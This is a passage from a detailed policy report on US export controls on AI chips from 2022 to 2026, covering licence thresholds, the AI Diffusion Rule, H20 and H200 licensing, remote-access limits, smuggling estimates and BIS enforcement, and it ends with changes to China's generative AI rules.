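The slower connection mattered most when thousands of chips had to work together on one model, and engineers could partly program around it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in late 2024, long after BIS had stopped new sales of the chip.

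It did so in a revision announced on 17 October 2023, which dropped the connection test. Under the new text, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. Slower chips needed one if they had a high *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS wanted to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of small, efficient chips. There were three lower combinations:

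- a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92
- a TPP of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2

| Chip | TPP | Connection (GB per second) | Performance density | Covered in October 2022? | Covered in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
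| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No |

The revision also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, many in the Middle East and Central Asia, and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS described the package as closing loopholes, and the press expected updates at least once a year.

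The new limits were to start on 17 November 2023, a month after they were announced. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips that summer, most of them for delivery in 2024. On 23 October, six days after the announcement, the government told Nvidia that the limits on its data-centre chips took effect immediately.

Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. It also sold a version of its best gaming card in China that was slowed to a TPP of about 4,700. Both products complied with the rules, as Netscape's 40-bit browser had. With an exact threshold, honest exporters know whether a product is allowed and how fast it can be.

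The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth. A chip running an AI model to answer questions spends much of its time reading data from memory, and the H20 could do this faster than the H100. It was therefore much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

### Memory and chipmaking tools, December 2024

On 2 December 2024, BIS introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. Companies need these stacks to build their own AI chips. The rule set a threshold that every stack then in production exceeded. According to BIS's summary, it also added controls on chipmaking equipment and on some foreign products made with American technology, and clarified the controls on certain software keys.

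By August 2024, when it was publicly known that the US was drafting the limits, Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean maker Samsung. Chinese customers reportedly provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. After the rules were published, exporters had another 29 days, until 31 December, to comply with the memory controls. Memory bought in 2024 can go into a Chinese chip in 2026, so the delay weakened the controls for much longer than a month. How much longer depends on the size of the stockpile, which outsiders can only estimate.

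During the months of drafting, BIS also narrowed the rules in return for allies' cooperation. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment that chip factories need, and about 30 other countries from the new limits on foreign-made equipment.

A rule on factories followed in January 2025. Manufacturers had asked for clearer checks, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires a factory to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has official approval or the chip is demonstrably simpler. In April 2026 BIS (2026) moved designers' deadline to apply for approval to 31 December 2026. In November it gave designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to rebut the presumption.

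### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced its widest chip rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Earlier rules had named the countries that needed a licence. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, and then exempted or limited countries in three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Terms |
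|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost no limits |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia | Limits on total computing power |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | Presumption of refusal |

Each middle-tier country could receive chips totalling 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer could take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count toward that total. Companies that passed a security review could get more. A cloud company approved for worldwide sales had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in first-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models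 for the first time.

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, which was also the deadline for comments, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This gave the next administration 115 days to decide whether to keep the rule before those requirements applied. Nvidia and other companies objected, as did the governments of countries placed in the second tier.

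On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the rule, replace it "in the future" and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The department published three guidance documents the same day. One warned of the consequences of letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models. Another concerned Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The department first announced that using them "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, but it soon dropped those words and warned only of a risk of violation.

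In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the announcement was a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. The department said it was not, because the repeal had only begun and the announcement merely described how officials would use their discretion. It relied on a 2018 appeals court decision about when an agency's action is final enough for a court to review.

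GAO rejected that argument on 12 May 2026, 364 days after the announcement. The court's test determines when a private party may sue, whereas GAO had to decide what Congress may oversee. GAO did not treat the planned repeal as a rule because it was unfinished. But it found that the department's order to staff not to enforce the existing text was a rule, because the order applied to every exporter and governed future conduct. The department had not asked for comments on the order or described it as a draft.

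The decision had little practical effect. GAO cannot compel a department to act, and the statement had already been guiding exporters for a year. In principle, Congress could have used its special procedure to void the non-enforcement policy, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which was still on the books, would have bound exporters again. But a resolution of disapproval needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and this one would have rejected the President's own policy.

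BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, 555 days after promising to do so and 673 days after publishing the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept two parts: a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made ones. It adds that the delay left exporters unsure for 18 months whether some earlier BIS guidance, which the rule had written into law, still applied.

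The rule was announced as covering almost the whole world, and its text closely matched that scope, but it was never enforced. Opponents did not have to win in court or persuade Congress, because the compliance date fell after a change of government.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date, the new administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 thresholds. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence for China, and days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed. BIS published no new threshold, so other companies learned of these criteria from Nvidia's disclosure to investors. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, faced the same requirement for its own China-market chip.

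Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments that quarter. Chinese companies had ordered H20s heavily in the first months of the year, so the ban, like the memory controls, took effect after buyers had prepared for it.

On 14 July, 96 days after the letter, Nvidia announced a reversal: the government had assured it that it would receive licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and linked the decision to talks in which the United States wanted China to supply rare earths, metals used in electronics. In August President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. By the end of August the government had not issued a regulation requiring the payment.

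Officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers writing software for American chips and reduce Huawei's revenue. Opponents answered that Chinese AI companies lacked computing power more than anything else, and that Huawei could not make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. The disagreement depends largely on how many chips Huawei can produce, which is also why the memory controls matter.

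Chinese companies bought few H20s after the United States lifted its ban. Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Someone looking only at deliveries would think the American ban was still in force, but Beijing was now holding back sales.

### Case-by-case licences for the H200

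Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, 15,824, but more and faster memory. Its TPP is almost seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the threshold that BIS set in 2023.

BIS turned this into law 38 days later. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, officials review applications for China and Macau case by case when a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just within these limits. BIS had previously presumed it would deny licences for such chips. It expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because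 exporters are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

To qualify, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- the chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay any American customer's order
- exports will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users
- China and Macau together will receive at most 50% as many units of the chip as American users have
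- the Chinese buyer will check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment in the United States

Much of this list protects American buyers from shortages. The 50% cap limits what China receives, but it grows with American sales. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could ask to send 300,000 to China. Those 300,000 chips would have a combined TPP of about 4.7 billion, six times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed India until the end of 2027. The cap applies to each product separately, so the allowance for an older chip stops growing once American buyers move to newer ones.

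The easier policy covers only exports that leave from the United States. For chips shipped from another country or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, BIS still presumes that it will deny a licence. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so an H200 bound for China has to enter the United States first to qualify. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that US tariffs on chips with the same performance rose at the same time. The new tariff was 25%, the share Trump had asked for. Collecting the money as an import tariff may have been a way to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

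The January rule gave exporters less freedom than officials had announced because its drafters attached conditions, as had happened with the 1996 offer on 56-bit encryption. It still clearly loosened the 2023 controls. The TPP below which a chip had some chance of a licence rose from 4,800 to 21,000 in 26 months, faster than the export limits on computer speed had risen in the late 1990s.

### Affiliates of listed companies

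BIS keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence for some or all American goods. The best known is the Entity List. Until 2025, a listing applied only to the company named. When BIS listed Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023, several of its subsidiaries could keep buying until BIS listed them two years later.

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. According to the law firm Skadden's alert *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the ownership can be direct or indirect, and the stakes of several listed owners are added together. A joint venture would therefore be covered if two listed companies each owned 25% of it. Exporters would have to trace the owners of every customer, but BIS would no longer need to find and name each new subsidiary.

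The rule applied for 42 days. In October China announced broad controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened to double the price of Chinese goods with new tariffs. The two governments then reached a truce, and on 10 November BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026.

BIS extended its suspension of the expanded end-user controls for affiliates to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). It gave no reason and did not consider the comments it had received on the rule. On the same day, China extended its own suspensions by two months, Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* for the state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese suspensions covered tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American organisations and measures against 11 companies.

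Ma's report says both governments acted after a call between senior officials on Friday 6 November. The American notice was stamped as filed the previous afternoon, so the two sides had evidently agreed on the exchange before the call. The United States can restore the rule by letting the suspension lapse, which makes the rule useful in negotiations. There is no good evidence that BIS wrote it for that purpose, and its design fits the older problem of unlisted subsidiaries well.

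### Remote access and the five added countries

These rules all governed where chips went, but they did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through a cloud service was outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014. From January 2026, a Chinese company might get a licence to install H200s in Beijing, while its subsidiary in Malaysia would almost certainly be refused one. Either could rent H200s from a Malaysian data centre without a licence.

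Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported in late August 2026 that the administration was preparing a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". BIS released the rule in mid-November, days after Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang resigned over ties to a former executive of a Singapore company that officials suspected of passing chips to China. It took effect on 19 November, about 80 days after the first report and 555 days after the May 2025 guidance on Chinese models.

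BIS (2026) unusually stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen another agency write a rule for BIS.

The new licence requirement applies to chips that an exporter knows will serve a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS judges applications case by case. Converted into H200s, the threshold is:

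12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. Reaching the same total would take about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s or more than 5,000 H20s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the threshold, and ran for about two months. A company that rented just under the limit could repeat that training run in about five months if it used its chips as efficiently. The threshold therefore allows training on the scale of a leading Chinese model of 2024, but should stop anyone from renting enough chips in one place to train the much larger models of 2026.

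Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several sites. How to count customers is less clear. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the limit as applying to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. If the limit applied to each customer separately, a data centre could rent 700 H200s to each of ten Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster expects the comments, due by 19 January 2027, to focus on the threshold and how to add up computing power.

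The rule's text is narrower than its press release, which presented the rule as a way to ensure that nobody could use data centres in third countries to get round the controls. Beyond the threshold, the text exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what online shops and social media show their users, because BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same threat. ByteDance, which runs TikTok, probably gains most from the exemption. But the same chips can switch between recommending videos and training a language model, and only the data centre and its customer can easily tell which they are being used for.

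The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. If they do not, they "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS plans to punish them mainly by blocking further chip exports to them. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

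A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporters meet reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly reports. The exemption covers only the requirement for these five countries. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but BIS's summary lists no exemption from the limit on what it may rent to Chinese customers there.

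The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted chip sales to its middle tier of well over 100 countries. Its replacement adds five countries to the 40 or so that already needed a licence. This expands the rules BIS had actually been enforcing and closes a gap open since the first chip limits of 2022.

Companies reacted before any deadline had passed. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, that Nvidia had warned its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. By 5 December the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The figure does not separate business that needs a licence from business that companies dropped out of caution, so it does not show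 how much was over-compliance. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies may train their models at home and keep using rented chips abroad to run them.

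## How the chip rules were enforced, 2022–2026

After October 2022 nobody could legally send Nvidia's fastest AI chips to China without a licence. Smugglers sent large numbers there anyway, mostly through front companies and resellers in Southeast Asia. Because they hide their shipments, every count of the smuggled chips is an estimate.

### Chips diverted to China

CNAS (2023), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that hundreds, or possibly low thousands, of controlled AI chips entered China illegally that year. This was a best guess, based mainly on a few accounts of underground markets. Allen, an analyst who testified to the House science committee, also knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when BIS banned the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. His industry sources told him that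 large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. Journalists at The Information, a technology news site, interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in 2024, and each network showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

CNAS (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a wide range on either side. It searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among the listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for single cards about 400, which implied that some 100,000 H100s were on sale at the end of the year. Sellers can exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips twice, and CNAS itself called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

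The most detailed estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It averages two calculations. The first uses cases known from indictments and press investigations, which involve about 157,000 diverted or missing chips. Epoch converted these to 282,000 *H100-equivalents*, a unit of computing speed in which a newer chip counts as more than one H100. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the H100-equivalent total.

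Epoch discounted these allegations, since some may be false, and then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. If the genuine allegations covered 100,000 chips, the true total would therefore be 400,000, with a range of 125,000 to a million. The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation, because Epoch based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

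The second calculation multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 resellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Reporters had found 70 to 100 resellers but seldom learned how much each one sold. Epoch took much of this method from CNAS, so the two groups' similar results are not independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure when it projected smuggling in 2025.

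| Year | Estimate by | Chips, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CNAS | Hundreds | Up to the low thousands |
| 2024 | CNAS | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

Epoch's central estimate of smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, because smugglers switched to Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. Its estimate for the two years combined is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

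Company records provide another kind of evidence. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's own inspections of its data centres found about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Epoch therefore set its lowest estimate of the chips diverted to China in this case at zero.

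Trade statistics provide evidence independent of sellers and court cases. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 100,000 chips. But some of these servers may contain no AI chips. Customs offices also record trade differently, so a legal shipment through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. These figures cover only one route.

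### Staff, budget and inspections

BIS has a small staff for the volume of trade it polices. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs it, told a House committee on 14 July 2026 that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked for more than twice as many people. The table combines the figures in Kessler (2026) with the overall budget in Legis1 (2026), a news service that covers Congress.

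| | Financial year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | About $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

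The number of officials abroad is uncertain. In February 2026, Kamlager-Dove said in *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks* that BIS had only 11 export control officers overseas. Kessler's figure of 25 may include funded posts that BIS had not yet filled, since Congress raised the agency's budget by 23% for 2026.

These officers carry out *end-use checks*, visits to confirm that a buyer has the goods and uses them as promised. They made more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in the 2024 financial year, covering every kind of controlled product, according to *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026). If 11 officers did all of them, each made about 127, or one every two working days. Allen described a case in which smugglers prepared for an inspection by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

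BIS handled more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024, worth over $500 billion. An executive order generally gives the agencies 90 days to settle an application, although the count can pause while they wait for information. Approval was not the main delay for the H200, which BIS opened to Chinese buyers in January 2026. By mid-July BIS had approved licences worth about $10 billion, but Kessler said very few of the chips had shipped. By then BIS had also gone eight months without adding a company to its Entity List, during the trade truce with China, and members of both parties complained about this at the July hearing.

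### Prosecutions and settlements

BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. By mid-July 2026, its administrative penalties for the year had reached twice the 2025 amount.

| Date | Company or defendants | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cadence Design Systems | Exported chip-design software to companies on the Entity List | $95 million penalty from BIS |
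| February 2026 | Applied Materials | Exported chipmaking machines to a listed company | $252 million settlement |
| Early 2026 | Three people in the Supermicro case | Allegedly diverted servers with AI chips through Southeast Asia | Indictment over $2.5 billion of servers |
| By July 2026 | Bosch | Diversion of microelectronics and car software to a listed company | $36 million settlement |

The largest civil penalties involved software and machines used to design and make chips. The government has mostly pursued smugglers of finished AI chips through criminal cases against individuals and small companies. In one, the Texas company Hao Global reached a plea deal over 1,776 H100s. In the much larger Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants sold servers to a front company that had no room to use them, and that at least $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

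Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that the fines were too low to deter violators (Peters 2026). The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Applied Materials paid the maximum, about $252 million, so its illegal sales were worth about $126 million.

A rough calculation supports Peters' complaint. Smugglers often resell chips for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so $1 million of chips would bring a profit of $500,000 to $1 million. The maximum civil fine would be $2 million. If the chance of detection is one in four, as Epoch assumed, the expected fine is $500,000, equal to the lower estimate of the profit. A prison sentence is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom American courts can reach. A front company in another country can close before anyone collects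 the fine.

Penalties are also small compared with the trade. In the 2025 financial year, BIS enforcement cost $87 million and produced about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution for all controlled goods, or about a ninth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment. Peters correctly presented the same figures as proof that enforcement earns more than it costs, but they don't prove that it deters smugglers.

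### The guidance of 31 May 2026

The smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) addressed those purchases. It stated that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, even when the buyer itself is somewhere else. Chips sold to an Alibaba subsidiary in Malaysia would therefore need a licence, just as they would if sold to Alibaba in Hangzhou.

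BIS first imposed this requirement in November 2023. In January 2025 it moved the part covering the fastest chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, which it gave up enforcing that May. Exporters then had to work out whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS said it had not, because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. The non-enforcement policy therefore covered only sales to buyers without a Chinese parent.

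The guidance also let "bona fide" data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules keep using, storing and servicing chips they already had "until further notice".

FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats this permission as an admission that enforcement had failed. Operators would need it only if companies had already sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries without licences. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement by the committee's Republican chairman, praised the administration for closing a "loophole", which also implies that a gap had existed. An anonymous memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington two days before the guidance, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*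 (2026). Some officials reportedly shared the critics' worry.

The department says it has enforced the requirement continuously since November 2023. Trade lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) also saw the document as more a clarification than a new restriction, although China's commerce ministry denounced it. The department's legal case is reasonable, because a promise not to enforce a rule's new requirements need not cover an old requirement that the rule had only moved. Its case on practice is weaker, because for 383 days exporters had an official promise not to enforce the rule that now contained the requirement, and no public statement that part of the rule still applied.

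Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips sold in that period. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* cites one unnamed source's guess of hundreds of thousands. If that is roughly right, Chinese companies bought about as many chips through foreign subsidiaries as smugglers brought into China in 2025.

The same promise may have weakened the January 2025 rule that makes chip factories presume an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Elizabeth Warren argued that the presumption matters only if the chip needs a licence, and that the AI Diffusion Rule imposed that requirement for most countries. Without it, a factory could again make advanced chips for an unvetted buyer in a third country, as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had done for a front company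 working for Huawei. Kessler had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would break the rules, but according to Warren he did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement.

### Megaspeed and the November rule

The Megaspeed investigation shows how slowly enforcement can move even when officials have a suspect. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

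The New York Times gave a less orderly account on 9 November 2026, reporting that Commerce's investigators had to stop suddenly late in 2025, according to Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department, which would fit the official version. It adds that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November.

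BIS released its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, the same day as the joint statement and days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have hastened the release, but it cannot have been the rule's origin, because officials were reportedly preparing the rule in August. Senators had also written to Commerce on 12 November asking it to act on remote access and smuggling, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

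The Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December came too late to affect the rule's text. Huang, by then back in his post, told the senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said that Nvidia had complied with the law and that diversion happened after server makers had bought the chips. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

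Huang's account points to a weakness in the controls. Nvidia often does not know who ends up with a chip it sells to a server maker, and the server maker may know only the first buyer. Even a direct customer can refuse to cooperate. Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, though Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia has since developed software to locate its chips, but Huang said some customers and countries might not accept it.

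### Whether leaky controls still worked

Supporters and critics of the controls mostly accept that chips are smuggled on a large scale. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants more money for BIS, argued that the controls had hampered China even though smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of chips. CNAS concluded that smuggling had probably undermined the controls significantly, and estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 30% of the computing power China added in 2024 for running AI models.

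Epoch's figures allow a rough test. They imply that by the end of 2025 China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally, from imports and its own factories. Diverted chips come on top of that:

| Diverted chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Diverted share |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 1.5 million | 19% |
| 660,000 (central) | 1.9 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 2.8 million | 57% |

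Epoch also put its central estimate of smuggling, 660,000, at about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world stock of some 22 million and a Chinese share of between 8% and 9%. How much the controls achieved depends on the share China would have had without them, which nobody knows. If it were 15%, or 3.3 million, the controls would have withheld 2.1 million had there been no smuggling. Smuggling would have offset a little under a third of that at the central estimate and about three-quarters at the high estimate.

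Chinese buyers have paid up to twice the normal price for chips, which also suggests that the controls restrict supply. Smugglers profit from these high prices, which tighter rules can raise. When the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China within about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch used.

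China's own factories have not filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to the higher cost of large-scale production under the controls on chipmaking machines, and to unreliable software for Chinese chips. Because it is easier to smuggle a server than to replace a production line, the controls on machines may have had a more lasting effect than those on finished chips.

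The performance of Chinese AI models is harder to interpret. The senators who wrote to Commerce in November cited estimates that China's best models trail American ones by six to nine months. A short lag could mean that the controls failed, or that Chinese developers did well with fewer chips. Chinese developers could also rent American chips in other countries, which was legal in many cases until the November rule. None of the diversion estimates count these rented chips.

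## AI laws that changed between draft and enforcement, 2023–2026

The chip rules limit which companies can get AI hardware. Other laws, most of them passed since 2023, govern what developers do with the models they train. Lawmakers and regulators softened nearly all of these laws before anyone enforced them. Some now cover fewer firms or uses, some require less of the firms they cover, and some start later than planned. Postponed requirements will take effect automatically unless legislators delay them again, while restoring a deleted requirement would mean amending the law again.

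| Law | Firms and uses covered | Duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI rules | Fewer | Lighter | Not postponed |
| Italy: order against ChatGPT | Unchanged | A suspension became a list of conditions | Immediate |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Much the same | Much the same, with new bans added | 12 to 16 months later |
| California: SB 1047 to SB 53 | Main duties now depend on revenue | Much lighter | One year later |
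| New York: RAISE Act | Main duties now depend on revenue | Lighter | About nine months later |
| Colorado: AI Act | Unchanged by the 2025 delay | Unchanged by the 2025 delay | Five months later |

### China's rules on generative AI

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content). *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) translates the draft. The final rules followed in July and took effect on 15 August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces them in English.

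| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | Appears to cover research and development | Exempt unless the public is offered the service |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
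| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban dropped, but providers may not collect unnecessary personal data |
| Overuse | Protect all users from dependence | Protect minors |
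| Security assessment and filing | Every public service | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) where no other law sets a penalty | No amounts of its own |

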